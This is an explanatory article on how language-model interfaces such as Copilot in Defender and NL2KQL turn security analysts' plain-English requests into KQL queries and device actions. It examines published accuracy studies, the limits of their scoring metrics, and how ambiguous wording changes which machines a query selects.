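# Natural-language interfaces to security tools: how requests are mistranslated and what keeps mistakes from becoming actions

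## How a typed request becomes a query or an action

A natural-language interface to a security tool uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, to turn a request in ordinary words into something the tool can run. The result may be a database query, which only reads records, or a command, which can disconnect a computer from the network or lock an employee out of an account. Most people who type these requests work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them.

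### The analyst's tools

Much of a SOC analyst's work starts with an alert, a notice that some activity, such as a burst of failed sign-ins followed by a successful one, resembles an attack. The analyst has to decide whether the attack is real, find out what else the attacker reached, and stop it. Microsoft Defender, a suite of protection tools, groups related alerts into an "incident" so that the analyst can handle them as one attack.

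Security tools get their evidence from telemetry, the records of activity that computers, networks and applications send them. A laptop reports which programs it started and which addresses it contacted, and a firewall reports the traffic it passed or blocked. A SIEM (security information and event management) system, such as Microsoft's Sentinel, stores telemetry from many sources and lets analysts search it. An endpoint tool runs on the laptops and servers themselves, and it can act on them as well as send telemetry. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* includes an antivirus scan, a restriction on which programs may run, and isolation, which cuts the device off from the network except for its connection to the security tool. Isolation is a form of containment, a term for actions that limit an attack. Analysts can increasingly search records and take actions in the same place.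 Microsoft has extended a preview that brings the full range of SIEM functions into the Defender portal (*Ignite 2026*, 2026).

To search telemetry, an analyst normally has to write in a query language. For Sentinel and Defender this is KQL, the Kusto Query Language, which is read-only: a KQL query can find a compromised laptop but cannot touch it. A search for every device that contacted the internet address 203.0.113.7 in the past seven days could look like this:

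```
DeviceNetworkEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(7d)
| where RemoteIP == "203.0.113.7"
| distinct DeviceId, DeviceName
```

The first line picks the table where Defender keeps the network activity of the devices it monitors. The next two lines keep only the rows with the right time and remote address, and the last line lists each device once. The query is easy to read but harder to write, because the writer must already know that this table exists, that it holds network activity, and that its column for the remote address is called RemoteIP. These details are part of the schema, the list of tables, columns and data types that a query may refer to. Microsoft lists about 40 Defender tables and about 70 Sentinel tables, with some overlap, that its language-model features can query. Several of them may hold network connections, and they do not all use the same column names.

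Writing the query is the bottleneck, because an analyst may know exactly what to look for and still lose half an hour to syntax and table names, or wait for a colleague who knows them. According to *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, some hunting investigations take days or even weeks. However, Microsoft sells a product meant to shorten that work, and the estimate covers the whole investigation, not just query writing. Microsoft also offers a menu-driven query builder, which it recommends to analysts who do not yet know KQL. With a typed request, analysts don't need the menus either. One use Microsoft intends for Copilot in Defender, its language-model assistant, is to let junior analysts at a government agency hunt for threats in plain English before they are proficient in KQL. These analysts gain the most from having their requests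 translated, but they are also the least able to check the resulting queries.

### One sentence, three tasks

Suppose that an analyst learns that attackers control the server at 203.0.113.7 (internet standards reserve this block of addresses for examples) and types:

> Isolate the machines that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week.

This is grammatically a single order, but it combines a search, a choice of targets and an action. The search looks for machines with a record of contact with that address in that period, and the action takes machines off the network. The choice is which of the machines found should go offline, and the analyst wrote only "the machines". The analyst may have pictured a few laptops, but the search may also return the company's mail server, or a scanner the security team was using to probe the suspicious address.

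KQL can express the search, but it cannot isolate a device. To do that, the system needs a tool call, which is a structured instruction that a language model writes to make another program do something. Here the call would contain the operation (isolate), a device identifier and perhaps a reason for the log. A faithful translation of the analyst's sentence, one that does what the analyst meant, therefore needs a query, a decision about which machines in the results to isolate, and a tool call for each of those machines. Microsoft advises users of its hunting features to ask for one task at a time, but people under pressure do not reliably do so.

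### From words to effect

The process starts with the analyst's request, which is often ambiguous. "Last week" may mean the past seven days or the previous calendar week. "Connected" may or may not include an attempt that the firewall blocked. In its own advice, Microsoft gives the example of "logins", which could mean logins to a device or to a cloud service. The language of the request also matters, because Microsoft developed and evaluated Copilot in Defender mainly in English and warns that it is less accurate in other languages.

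The model receives more than these words. Security Copilot, the service that runs Copilot in Defender, first puts the request through what Microsoft calls grounding. It consults plugins, which are connectors to other products and data sources, and sends the language model a modified prompt. The added context can include the schema, without which the model would have to guess table names, and the page on the analyst's screen. Microsoft says that in the Defender chat, still a preview feature, an analyst can ask about the current incident or device without naming it. The context can also include earlier turns of the conversation, so that the model can interpret "now only the servers" as a follow-up. Each addition helps the model interpret an ambiguous request, but it can also lead to the wrong interpretation. If the analyst has an incident about the finance department on screen, the model could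 take "the machines" to mean only the machines in that incident. It may also keep applying a restriction from three questions ago that the analyst has forgotten.

From this material the model writes a query or a tool call. A KQL query needs a definite time span instead of "last week", and it must name a specific table, so the model has to choose both. If it chooses the table of device network activity, the query will miss a machine that has no Defender sensor and whose traffic only the firewall recorded. The model also generates code probabilistically, as Microsoft notes, so the same sentence may not produce the same query twice. Microsoft claims full support for queries of simple to medium complexity, but recommends that users validate those that combine filtering and aggregation with joins, which match rows from one table to rows from another. The running request needs a join if the analyst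 also wants to know who owns each machine and the owner's name is in a different table.

The database runs the query exactly as the model wrote it, against whatever telemetry it holds. A misspelt column name stops the run with an error message, but the query runs without an error if it uses a real column that holds the wrong information or if records are missing.

The model then reads the rows that the query returned and summarizes them in ordinary language. This step is a second opportunity for error, because the summary can misstate the results of a correct query. Microsoft tests Copilot's outputs for "groundedness", meaning whether the source data support each claim in the text. Another risk is that some of the text in telemetry, such as file names and email subject lines, comes from attackers, and the model reads that text too.

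The final step may be an action, such as isolating the devices the query returned. An error in the query can therefore affect the wrong devices. A device that was returned by mistake could be isolated, and if the query missed a compromised device, the attacker keeps access while the analyst believes the incident is resolved. Even when the query is correct, the system can choose the wrong operation or device identifier. Microsoft describes Security Copilot's processing as iterative, so it may repeat some of these steps for a single request, and an early misreading can affect the later rounds.

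### Interfaces that search, recommend or act

How far a request gets along this path depends on what the interface is allowed to do. Some interfaces only search, others recommend a response for a person to carry out, and some agents carry out the response themselves. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out several tool calls in sequence to complete a task. Product names don't reliably show these differences, and Copilot in Defender is one example.

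Its query assistant is a search interface. The analyst opens the page for advanced hunting, Defender's tool for querying raw telemetry, and types a question into a side pane. Copilot returns a KQL query, and according to Microsoft a link below it, "See the logic behind the query", opens an explanation of how Copilot arrived at it. The analyst can then run the query or move it to the editor and change it first. A setting runs each generated query automatically instead. For the running request, the assistant can supply the search but cannot isolate anything, because its only product is a KQL query and KQL has no command for that. The worst direct result is a wrong answer, though the analyst may then act on it.

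The same side pane has a second mode, the Threat Hunting Agent, which is in preview and is the default. One of Microsoft's sample questions for it is similar to the running request: "Which devices communicated with IPs in France in the last 24 hours?" The agent writes the KQL query and runs it without waiting for the analyst. It then replies in prose in the side pane, while the query, a table of results and a chart appear in the main window. It keeps the context of the session, proposes follow-up questions and suggests an action when it determines that a response is necessary. If the analyst selects the suggestion, a form opens with the type of action and the targets already filled in, but nothing happens to any device until the analyst completes the form. An analyst can therefore go quickly from asking a question to isolating a device without reading any KQL.

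Copilot in Defender also recommends actions that nobody asked for. When an analyst opens an incident, its guided responses appear as a column of cards. Microsoft sorts them into four groups:

- triage, which classifies the incident as a real attack, a false alarm or merely informational;
- containment;
- investigation;
- remediation, which applies a response to particular devices, accounts or files.

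Each card names the entity that the recommended action would affect and gives a reason for the action. The analyst selects the action to apply it, but its button is grey if they lack permission. Administrators can upload their organisation's response guidelines, which shape the recommendations.

Most of Copilot's other features explain security information. They summarise incidents, devices and user accounts, describe what a suspicious script or file does, condense reports on known attackers and draft the report at the end of an incident. Some parts work without a prompt, including the Security Alert Triage Agent, which Microsoft calls autonomous. It investigates alerts and judges which of them represent real attacks. Its output is a verdict and the reasoning behind it, so working independently of the analyst does not mean it can act on the network.

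Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint protection, offers an interface with both. Elastic's *Streamlining the Security Analyst Experience* describes agents that can start "workflows", stored sequences of response steps that most of the industry calls playbooks. An analyst can type "Please create a case for this attack, and notify my team in Slack", and the agent starts the stored steps. Isolating a host takes a single workflow action. An organisation can also let the entire sequence run without a typed request. In Elastic's example, the system has already isolated the host by the time the analyst learns of the attack from a message in the team's chat channel. The analyst then reviews the evidence and eventually releases the machine. This is a vendor's scenario, not the record of an incident, but it shows that the human check now comes after the isolation instead of before it.

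Microsoft is moving in the same direction with Perception, a platform of security agents it announced on 17 November 2026. Its playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, people must approve high-impact actions. Microsoft uses "actuator" for the part that turns an agent's decision into an effect on a real system. Four agents for defenders and one for reconnaissance are now generally available, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*. The defensive agents triage alerts, investigate attacks, write detection rules and apply threat intelligence.

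### How common these interfaces are in late 2026

Language models are now common in SOCs, if a survey by Dropzone AI is right. Dropzone sells AI for investigating alerts, so it benefits from that impression. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported the results on 11 November: 39% of respondents use AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% use it for autonomous investigations. This may be because respondents' organisations never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts, and only 2% fully investigate every one.

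These percentages cover AI in SOCs generally, including automatic triage systems that nobody types questions into. The availability of typed interfaces is easier to establish than their use. Microsoft now includes Security Copilot for all eligible customers of Microsoft 365 E5, one of its subscriptions for large organisations, so many SOCs can query Defender's telemetry by typing a request, even though they never set out to buy a tool for this. Neither the survey nor the licence terms show how many of their analysts do so, or for what share of their queries.

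## What it means for a generated query to be correct

A generated query can be correct in four senses. It parses if it obeys the grammar of KQL. It is schema-valid if every table and column it names also exists, whether or not they are the right ones. It matches an expert's query if both return the same records, and it is faithful if it does what the analyst meant. Each sense is more demanding than the one before, and checking it takes more:

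| The query... | To check this, one needs |
|---|---|
| parses | the text of the query |
| is schema-valid | the text and the schema |
| matches an expert's query | an expert's query for the same request, and data to run both on |
| is faithful | knowledge of what the analyst meant |

Software can check that a generated query is grammatical and fits the schema before running it. Comparing the query with an expert's is a method for laboratory tests, because an analyst who already had the expert's query would not need the model. Whether the query is faithful depends on what the analyst meant, and often the only evidence of that is the sentence they typed.

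### Passing one check and failing the next

The running example, a search for machines that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week, can go wrong at each of these points. If the model writes `ago(7d` without the closing bracket, the query does not parse. If it writes `where DestinationIP == "203.0.113.7"`, the query parses but is not schema-valid, because Defender's table of device network activity has no column with that name. Either way, the analyst gets an error message.

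No error appears if the model picks a real column that holds the wrong address:

```
DeviceNetworkEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(7d)
| where LocalIP == "203.0.113.7"
| distinct DeviceId, DeviceName
```

The query has one wrong word: the third line should use RemoteIP instead of LocalIP. Microsoft's Defender reference page, *advanced hunting devicenetworkevents table*, defines LocalIP as the address the communication came from. Microsoft's Azure Monitor reference for the same table defines LocalIP as the address of the local machine and RemoteIP as the address it was connecting to. The query therefore looks for company machines whose own address was 203.0.113.7. That address belongs to the attackers' server, so the query will almost certainly return nothing, and an analyst could mistake the empty result for good news.

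A query can also match an expert's query without being faithful to what the analyst meant. Suppose that on a Wednesday the analyst asks about the previous calendar week, Monday to Sunday, but the expert and the model both count back seven days. Their queries return identical records, and both miss a laptop that contacted the server only on the Monday of last week. Queries can also match by chance. A query that counts only successful connections returns the same devices as one that also counts failed attempts if every attempt in the test data succeeded.

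The order is not strict at the top, because a faithful query may return different records from the expert's. For example, the expert's query might list every connection while the model's lists each device once, but both would show the analyst which devices to look at.

### A published query with the wrong column

People confuse the two address columns too. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, studied how well models small enough for an ordinary computer can write KQL. The study comes mainly from the University of Virginia, and its authors have revised it since its release in December 2025. Their introduction gives a sample request, "which devices connected to 89.12.55.1 in the last week", together with a query to answer it. The query takes the past seven days of successful connections from DeviceNetworkEvents and then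 continues:

```
| summarize arg_max(Timestamp, LocalIP) by DeviceId
| where LocalIP == "89.12.55.1"
```

The `summarize` line keeps only the latest record for each device, including the device's own address. The `where` line then selects the devices where that address was 89.12.55.1. The caption accurately describes this as a search for devices that last connected *from* the address, but the request was for devices that connected *to* it.

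The query needs to filter on RemoteIP instead of LocalIP, and to do so before the `summarize` line reduces the results to one row per device. Suppose only the column were changed. If a laptop connected to 89.12.55.1 on Monday and to a news site on Tuesday, `summarize` would keep Tuesday's record and discard Monday's before the filter ran. Computers open new connections all day, so the query would miss nearly every machine it was supposed to find.

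Every column in the printed query exists, so the query would pass a schema check. The paper presents it as an illustration rather than a model's output, so the error does not count against any model. But five authors presumably read this six-line example, and the wrong column was still published. A junior analyst reading a generated query during an attack is less likely to notice such a mistake.

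### How NL2KQL builds a query

Microsoft's own method for this translation is NL2KQL, which Tang, Abdi and colleagues built around GPT-4 and first described in April 2024 (*NL2KQL*). It generates the queries in Security Copilot, including those of the query assistant in advanced hunting, according to a post on Microsoft's blog (xinye-tang, 2025, *Empowering Security Copilot with NL2KQL*).

In NL2KQL, GPT-4 writes the query, but most of the system is for selecting GPT-4's input and repairing its output. The process begins with a **Semantic Data Catalog**, which describes every table and column and lists the possible values of columns that have only a few. A language model adds a longer summary of each table, including when the table would be useful. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

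When a request arrives, the **Schema Refiner** removes the tables that the user has no permission to read. It then compares an embedding of the request with embeddings of the remaining tables and passes on the closest matches with all their columns. In the published tests, it passed on at most nine tables and at most five likely values per column. This keeps the prompt short, but GPT-4 can choose only from the tables it receives. If the request is about machines that "connected" and the refiner ranks nine other tables above DeviceNetworkEvents, the prompt will not include the table that the query needs.

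The Few-shot Selector adds worked examples, each pairing a request with a query. Tang and colleagues used two per request, from a store of 16 for Defender and 19 for Sentinel. A language model produced the examples. It wrote a query for randomly chosen tables, described that query in words, then repeated the process with the description added to its prompt to produce a second query. An example went into the store only if both queries passed the parser and their wording was at least 70% alike. This check filters out vague descriptions, but it measures the model's consistency rather than whether a person would agree with its output.

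The Prompt Builder combines the instructions, the selected schema, a guide to KQL syntax and good practice, the examples and the analyst's request into a prompt. The instructions tell GPT-4 to plan before it writes the query.

After GPT-4 writes the query, the **Query Refiner** runs Microsoft's KQL parser on it and tries to repair whatever the parser rejects. It adds missing brackets and operators. If the query contains a name that does not exist, the refiner substitutes a real table or column with a similar description, provided the similarity is at least 0.9 (the maximum is 1). In the running request, this could correctly replace an invented DestinationIP with RemoteIP. The high threshold makes a bad substitution less likely, but if one occurred, the query would run and give the wrong answer instead of producing an error message.

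### How Microsoft scored it

To test NL2KQL, SOC analysts wrote 427 pairs of requests and KQL queries that represented their daily work. Of these, 197 were for a Sentinel database with 23 tables and 230 were for a Defender database with 29. The analysts had not seen the worked examples in the store. Tang and colleagues had NL2KQL translate each request and compared the result with the analyst's query. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the scores, because GPT-4's output can vary even at its most predictable setting.

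In the formulas below, E is the expert's query and G is the generated one. T is the set of tables a query reads, F is the set of columns it filters on, and R is the set of rows it returns. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set.

```
table score  = |T(E) ∩ T(G)| / |T(G)|   if T(E) ⊆ T(G), otherwise 0
filter score = |F(E) ∩ F(G)| / |F(E) ∪ F(G)|
row score    = |R(E) ∩ R(G)| / |R(E) ∪ R(G)|
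```

The table score is 1 if the model's query reads the same tables as the expert's. If the expert's query reads only DeviceNetworkEvents and the model's query also reads a second table, the score is 1/2. The score is 0 if the model's query leaves out any table that the expert's query uses.

The filter score is the number of columns that both queries filter on, divided by the number that either filters on. For the mistaken query about 203.0.113.7, the expert's columns would be Timestamp and RemoteIP, and the model's would be Timestamp and LocalIP. They share one of three columns, so the score is 1/3. Tang and colleagues apply the same formula to the constants in the filters, such as addresses and dates. Here the constants are identical, so this second score is 1 even though the model's query filters on the wrong column.

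The row score applies the formula to results. If the expert's query returns ten machines, the generated query returns twelve, and eight appear in both lists, the score is 8/14, or 0.57. The mistaken LocalIP query returns nothing, so it would score 0 against any expert query that found at least one machine.

The table below shows the results for the full system and for versions from which Tang and colleagues had removed parts.

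| Configuration | Parses | Schema-valid | Table score | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, request only | 0.651 | 0.159 | 0.224 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4 with KQL guide | 0.959 | 0.341 | 0.373 | 0.173 |
| NL2KQL without Query Refiner | 0.986 | 0.940 | 0.822 | 0.527 |
| Full NL2KQL | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.822 | 0.534 |

Tang and colleagues call the schema-valid column the "semantic" score. It measures only whether a query is valid for the schema, so the mistaken LocalIP query would get full marks. Because "semantic" ordinarily refers to meaning, a reader could easily mistake NL2KQL's 96% semantic correctness for the share of requests it translated correctly.

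The row score comes closest to measuring what an analyst cares about, and it is much lower. An average of 0.534 could mean that about half the queries returned exactly the expert's results and the rest returned none of them, or that nearly every query's results overlapped with the expert's by about half. The average alone doesn't show which occurred, so it can't be read as 53% of queries being correct. These are very different kinds of failure when the results are used to choose which machines to take offline.

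The rows for GPT-4 alone show that correct grammar has little to do with the other measures. With a guide to KQL, GPT-4 wrote queries that parsed 96% of the time, but only a third of all its queries were schema-valid, because it was guessing at table and column names. The Query Refiner raised the share of schema-valid queries by two percentage points and the row score by less than one, so repairing a query until the parser accepts it evidently does little to bring its results closer to the expert's.

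These figures describe a 2023 version of GPT-4 and should not serve as an estimate of Security Copilot's current performance. The gap between a high validity score and a much lower score for results may have narrowed since then, but a validity score alone cannot show that it has.

### The Virginia study

Muzammil and colleagues tried nine newer models on the 230 Defender pairs from Microsoft's test. Four were large, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other five had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model translated the requests twice, once from the request alone and once inside a rebuilt version of NL2KQL.

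The authors also built a two-stage system in which DeepSeek Coder, a small model that specialises in code, drafts the query and Gemini 2.0 Flash corrects it using the relevant part of the schema. The selected results below include a further test on 83 queries that security practitioners had published for their own use.

| Configuration | Parses | Schema-valid | Table score | Filter columns | Filter constants |
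|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder, request only | 0.810 | 0.027 | 0.065 | 0.022 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5, request only | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.404 | 0.520 |
| GPT-5 in NL2KQL | 0.930 | 0.861 | 0.283 | 0.114 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o in NL2KQL | 0.961 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.385 | 0.549 |
| Two-stage system | 0.987 | 0.906 | 0.659 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| Two-stage system, practitioners' queries | 0.964 | 0.831 | 0.429 | 0.267 | 0.100 |

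The two-stage system has the best grammar and schema scores of all the systems the authors ran. Its scores fell short of those Microsoft published for NL2KQL, although Microsoft's average also covers the Sentinel requests. The second stage depends on the schema. When Gemini had to correct the drafts from its general knowledge of KQL, only 54% of the queries were schema-valid, compared with 75% for DeepSeek Coder inside the rebuilt NL2KQL, where the rule-based Query Refiner made the repairs. Adding more rules to DeepSeek Coder's prompt about using only the listed tables and columns did not help either, and its share of schema-valid queries fell to 60%.

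Unlike Microsoft's authors, Muzammil and colleagues state plainly that the "semantic" score is not a test of meaning. They use the table and filter scores as approximations of intent, and they work through an example that shows why one score is not enough. The request is for phishing emails within an eleven-minute window on 5 October 2022, leaving out those that impersonated someone. The expert's query reads the table EmailEvents and filters on three columns:

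- Timestamp, for the window;
- ThreatTypes, for phishing;
- EmailActionPolicy, to exclude messages caught by the policy against user impersonation.

DeepSeek Coder's query reads the same single table, EmailEvents, so the table score is 1/1 = 1. It filters only on Timestamp and ThreatTypes, so the two queries share two filter columns out of three, and the column score is 2/3. The generated query also searches for "Phishing" as well as "Phish" and lacks the name of the policy. If both queries give the same start and end times, they share three constants out of five, so the constant score is 0.6.

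DeepSeek Coder also misused a KQL operator, so its query would have failed with an error. With the operator corrected, the query would run and return phishing emails, including the impersonation attempts the analyst had asked to exclude. The results would come from the right table, and nothing on the screen would indicate that a condition was missing.

The paper traces another request through the two-stage system and finds a similar gap. DeepSeek Coder's draft is nearly right but does not parse. Gemini repairs the faulty line, and the finished query parses and reads the correct table but filters on the wrong column.

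Tuning a system for schema validity may even make it worse at choosing tables. The authors varied how many tables they passed to the models and settled on five, because that gave the highest share of schema-valid queries. With nine tables, the share fell from 90.6% to 87.7%, but the table score rose from 0.659 to 0.703. More tables give the models more column names to mix up, but also make it more likely that the right table is included. For an analyst, an invalid query is usually less of a problem than a valid query on the wrong table, because the invalid query produces an error.

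The results on the practitioners' queries are more worrying. The system already knew the tables, and 83% of its queries were schema-valid, but its score for constants was 0.100. Muzammil and colleagues call this a critical deployment risk, because the constants include the addresses, file hashes and times that determine what a query finds. Part of the drop may be unavoidable. An experienced analyst's query can contain file names or thresholds that the written request never mentions, so no model could reproduce them from it. In the running request, the analyst types out the address, so the model only has to copy it.

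### One expert query, several right answers

Low scores of this kind can occur even when the queries are right. Tang and colleagues point out that their test has one reference query per request, although several different queries may answer it equally well. The same fact often appears in more than one telemetry table, so a model that finds the same machines as the expert but uses a different table gets a table score of 0 for a good answer. On this view, the table and filter scores measure similarity to one analyst's habits and understate how often the queries are right.

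The row score is partly meant to answer this objection, since two queries that look nothing alike can return the same rows. But it can still count a useful query as a mismatch. If the expert's query lists forty connections and the generated query lists the three devices that made them, the rows do not match, even though the analyst would isolate the same three devices. Some of the gap between 0.534 and a perfect score must come from such differences, but Tang and colleagues do not report how much.

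The most striking case is GPT-5, which had the highest table score of the nine models, 0.700, when given the request alone. Inside NL2KQL, with the schema and examples, its table score fell to 0.283, while its share of schema-valid queries rose from 70% to 86%. Muzammil and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the scoring. The experts' queries are terse, so a model loses points for adding tables or conditions nobody asked for, even if the additions are harmless. The researchers also suspect that Gemini 2.0 Flash had an advantage, because Gemini wrote the worked examples and could easily imitate their style.

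Extra tables alone would explain GPT-5's average score of 0.283 only if it read three or four tables for each one the expert needed, since a query that reads the expert's single table and two others scores 1/3. Otherwise, it must often have left out the expert's table, either because it found an equivalent or because it chose badly. Comparing the queries' results would help show which, but Muzammil and colleagues report no row scores. The low score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 misunderstood the requests, and schema validity, on which it scored 86%, doesn't measure whether it understood them.

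Besides marking down good answers that differ from the single reference query, scoring can give full marks for tables and filters to a query that returns the opposite of what the analyst wanted. Suppose that a model writes `RemoteIP != "203.0.113.7"`, with "not equal" in place of "equal". The query is schema-valid, and its table, filter columns and constants all get full marks because the formulas compare names and values but ignore the operators between them. Yet it returns every device that connected to any address *except* the attackers' server, which in most companies means every device.

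This affects how to read the study's main claim, that the two-stage system costs 9.5 to 14 times less than the large models "at matched accuracy". The 230 queries cost $0.21 with the two-stage system, $2.02 with GPT-5 and $3.00 with GPT-4o. Accuracy here means schema validity, which the authors chose because it does not depend on a reference query. The saving is real for anyone who needs queries that run, but it is still unclear whether it holds for queries that answer the question.

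### Tests that score the answer

Another way to avoid the problem is to grade the answer and ignore the query. *Comparing Language Models of Different Scales for Security-Focused Tabular Query Generation* (Poladi and Dandapat, 2025), presented at the IJCNLP language-technology conference in December, reports a test of this kind. The "queries" in the title are questions in ordinary English, not KQL. Thirteen models received up to three related tables, such as sign-in records and device events, and had to write demanding security questions about them. Poladi and Dandapat also tested how well the models could reason through and answer such questions. Two people graded the work by hand.

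GPT-4.1 did best, with 82% of its answers correct, and the weakest models got 44%. For twelve of the thirteen models, the reasoning was right more often than the answer. DeepSeek V3 reasoned correctly in 96% of cases but answered correctly in 74%, and one of the smaller models, listed as o3-mini-2, reasoned correctly in 84% and answered correctly in 44%. A sound explanation is therefore limited evidence that the answer is right, including when a security tool shows the logic behind a query. The study had to expand its tables with synthetic records and included no models from 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

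*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) included models released in 2026. Its system, Sieve, works on raw log files that nobody has sorted into tables. Sieve shows a language model the request and samples of the log's message formats, and the model writes a short program, usually in Python, that searches the whole file. In May 2026 Luo and colleagues published a benchmark of 133 requests for five types of log, totalling about 659,000 lines. They found the correct rows for each request with hand-written programs and checked these against the logs.

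They score each answer with two fractions. Precision is the share of the returned rows that belong in the answer, and recall is the share of the rows that belong in the answer that the program returned. The F1 score combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An answer needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. One request was for invalid sequences of messages in DHCP, the protocol that assigns network addresses to computers. The model's program wrongly treated several forbidden sequences as normal. Its precision was 0.998, so almost every row it returned was a real violation, but its recall was only 0.19. An analyst who spot-checked the results would probably have found nothing wrong, even though about four-fifths of the violations were missing. The F1 score was about 0.32.

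On average, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.947 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.838. For requests that involve counting, grouping or comparing events over time, the averages were 0.925 and 0.764. Luo and colleagues developed their instructions with Gemini, using some of the DHCP requests, which may have put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. Every GPT-5.4 program that scored 0 ran without an error and returned the wrong rows in the right format. None of them triggered a retry, because Sieve sends a program back to the model if it crashes or produces output in the wrong format.

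These scores are not comparable with NL2KQL's much lower row score of 0.534, because the models are newer, they wrote Python instead of KQL, and Luo and colleagues scored them against a carefully specified answer instead of one analyst's query. Sieve is the only test described here with models from 2026, so these tests don't show how well such models write KQL for Defender or Sentinel.

To compare Sieve with people, Luo and colleagues wrote a quick script by hand for each request, of the sort an analyst might produce in a few minutes. On the complex requests, the average error, meaning the distance from a perfect F1 score, was 0.34 for these scripts and 0.10 for Sieve with Gemini. One handwritten search found only 42,000 of the 152,000 relevant lines because it covered two message types and the information also appeared in others. The figure for human error is an approximation, since the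 researchers were imitating a hurried analyst. Still, handwritten queries also fail silently, and analysts who don't use a generated query will often write their own in a rush.

Luo and colleagues ran each configuration five times, and a small fraction of the requests scored 0 on some runs and 1 on others. An analyst who types one of those requests twice may get a perfect answer one time and a worthless one the other, even though both programs run without an error.

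Even a carefully built answer key cannot remove all doubt about what a request means. For requests such as "return all network errors", Luo and colleagues sorted the log lines into those that an answer must, may or must not contain. Accepting the doubtful lines changed the scores by less than the normal variation between runs. But the researchers had already removed ambiguous wording from the requests where they could, and analysts do not edit their requests this way.

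## Ambiguous requests and the choice between asking and guessing

A query can miss what the analyst meant for three reasons. The request may be ambiguous, with words that have several readings, such as "last week". It may be underspecified, leaving out something the query needs, as "show sign-ins by the finance team" leaves out the time period. Or the request may have one sensible reading that the model mistranslates, as in the query that looked for the attackers' address in the LocalIP column. Asking the analyst can resolve an ambiguity or supply a missing detail, but it can't prevent the model from mistranslating a clear request, because the analyst has nothing to add.

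Most research on this problem concerns SQL, the standard query language for business databases, and rarely separates ambiguity from underspecification. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) call a question ambiguous if two or more valid queries answer it and could return different results, a definition that also covers underspecified questions. They call a question unanswerable if no query can answer it, for example because the database lacks the necessary column.

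### Where security requests are open

"Last week" can mean the past seven days or the previous calendar week. A query for the past seven days counts back from the present moment, but one for the calendar week also needs a first day and a time zone. KQL's function for finding the start of a week counts from Sunday, while many offices count from Monday. Defender records times in UTC, the international reference time, so for an analyst in New York in winter, a Monday-to-Sunday week in UTC ends at 7 p.m. on Sunday. Words such as "recent" are more ambiguous because they have no agreed boundary.

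"Connected to" suggests that the company's machine opened the connection. But an analyst worried about a server would probably also want to know which machines the server connected to and which tried to reach it and failed. The ActionType column in Defender's network table distinguishes these events. The seven-day query shown earlier does not filter on that column, so it returns all of them.

The scope of a request can be ambiguous in several ways. In "list the laptops and servers in finance", the words "in finance" may apply to the servers alone or to both, which Sullutrone and colleagues call attachment ambiguity. "Which accounts signed in to all the servers?" may refer to accounts that signed in to every server or to any of them. "The servers" may mean machines with a server operating system, machines on a list kept by the IT department, or anything that other machines connect to.

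Event names often group things that the telemetry records separately. A "login failure" could be a wrong password, an expired one, or a correct password that a security policy refused. An analyst looking for password guessing wants only the wrong passwords. The answer to "how many login failures" also depends on whether the query counts attempts or accounts, and the two counts can differ greatly. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a test question about how many accounts in a region made transactions with a certain bank. The official answer of 2,260 counts matching rows, while counting each account once gives 55.

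The meaning of a phrase such as "this device" depends on the conversation and what is on the screen. Suppose an analyst asks three questions about one laptop, opens the page of a second laptop to compare them, and types "isolate this device". The analyst could mean the second laptop, which is on the screen, or the first, which the questions were about. Tang and colleagues list follow-up questions in a chat among the things that make translation into KQL hard.

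### Seven machines and 24 readings

Suppose an analyst in New York types the running request, "Isolate the machines that connected to 203.0.113.7 last week", at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 25 November 2026. The telemetry holds seven relevant records:

| Machine | Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|---|
| LAPTOP-1 | Mon 16 Nov, 09:12 | Connected to 203.0.113.7 |
| LAPTOP-2 | Fri 20 Nov, 14:40 | Connected to 203.0.113.7 |
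| LAPTOP-3 | Tue 24 Nov, 11:05 | Connected to 203.0.113.7 |
| LAPTOP-4 | Thu 19 Nov, 16:20 | Tried to connect and failed |
| LAPTOP-5 | Sun 22 Nov, 21:00 | Connected to 203.0.113.7 |
| MAIL-1 | Thu 19 Nov, 03:30 | Accepted a connection from 203.0.113.7 |
| SCAN-1 | Fri 20 Nov, 10:15 | Connected during the security team's own scan |

Each of these readings is reasonable, and each selects different machines:

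| Reading | Machines selected |
|---|---|
| Past seven days, successful outgoing connections | LAPTOP-2, LAPTOP-3, LAPTOP-5, SCAN-1 |
| The same for the calendar week in New York time | LAPTOP-1, LAPTOP-2, LAPTOP-5, SCAN-1 |
| The same for the calendar week in UTC | LAPTOP-1, LAPTOP-2, SCAN-1 |
| Past seven days, with failed attempts | LAPTOP-2, LAPTOP-3, LAPTOP-4, LAPTOP-5, SCAN-1 |
| Past seven days, with incoming connections | LAPTOP-2, LAPTOP-3, LAPTOP-5, MAIL-1, SCAN-1 |
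| Past seven days, without the team's scanner | LAPTOP-2, LAPTOP-3, LAPTOP-5 |

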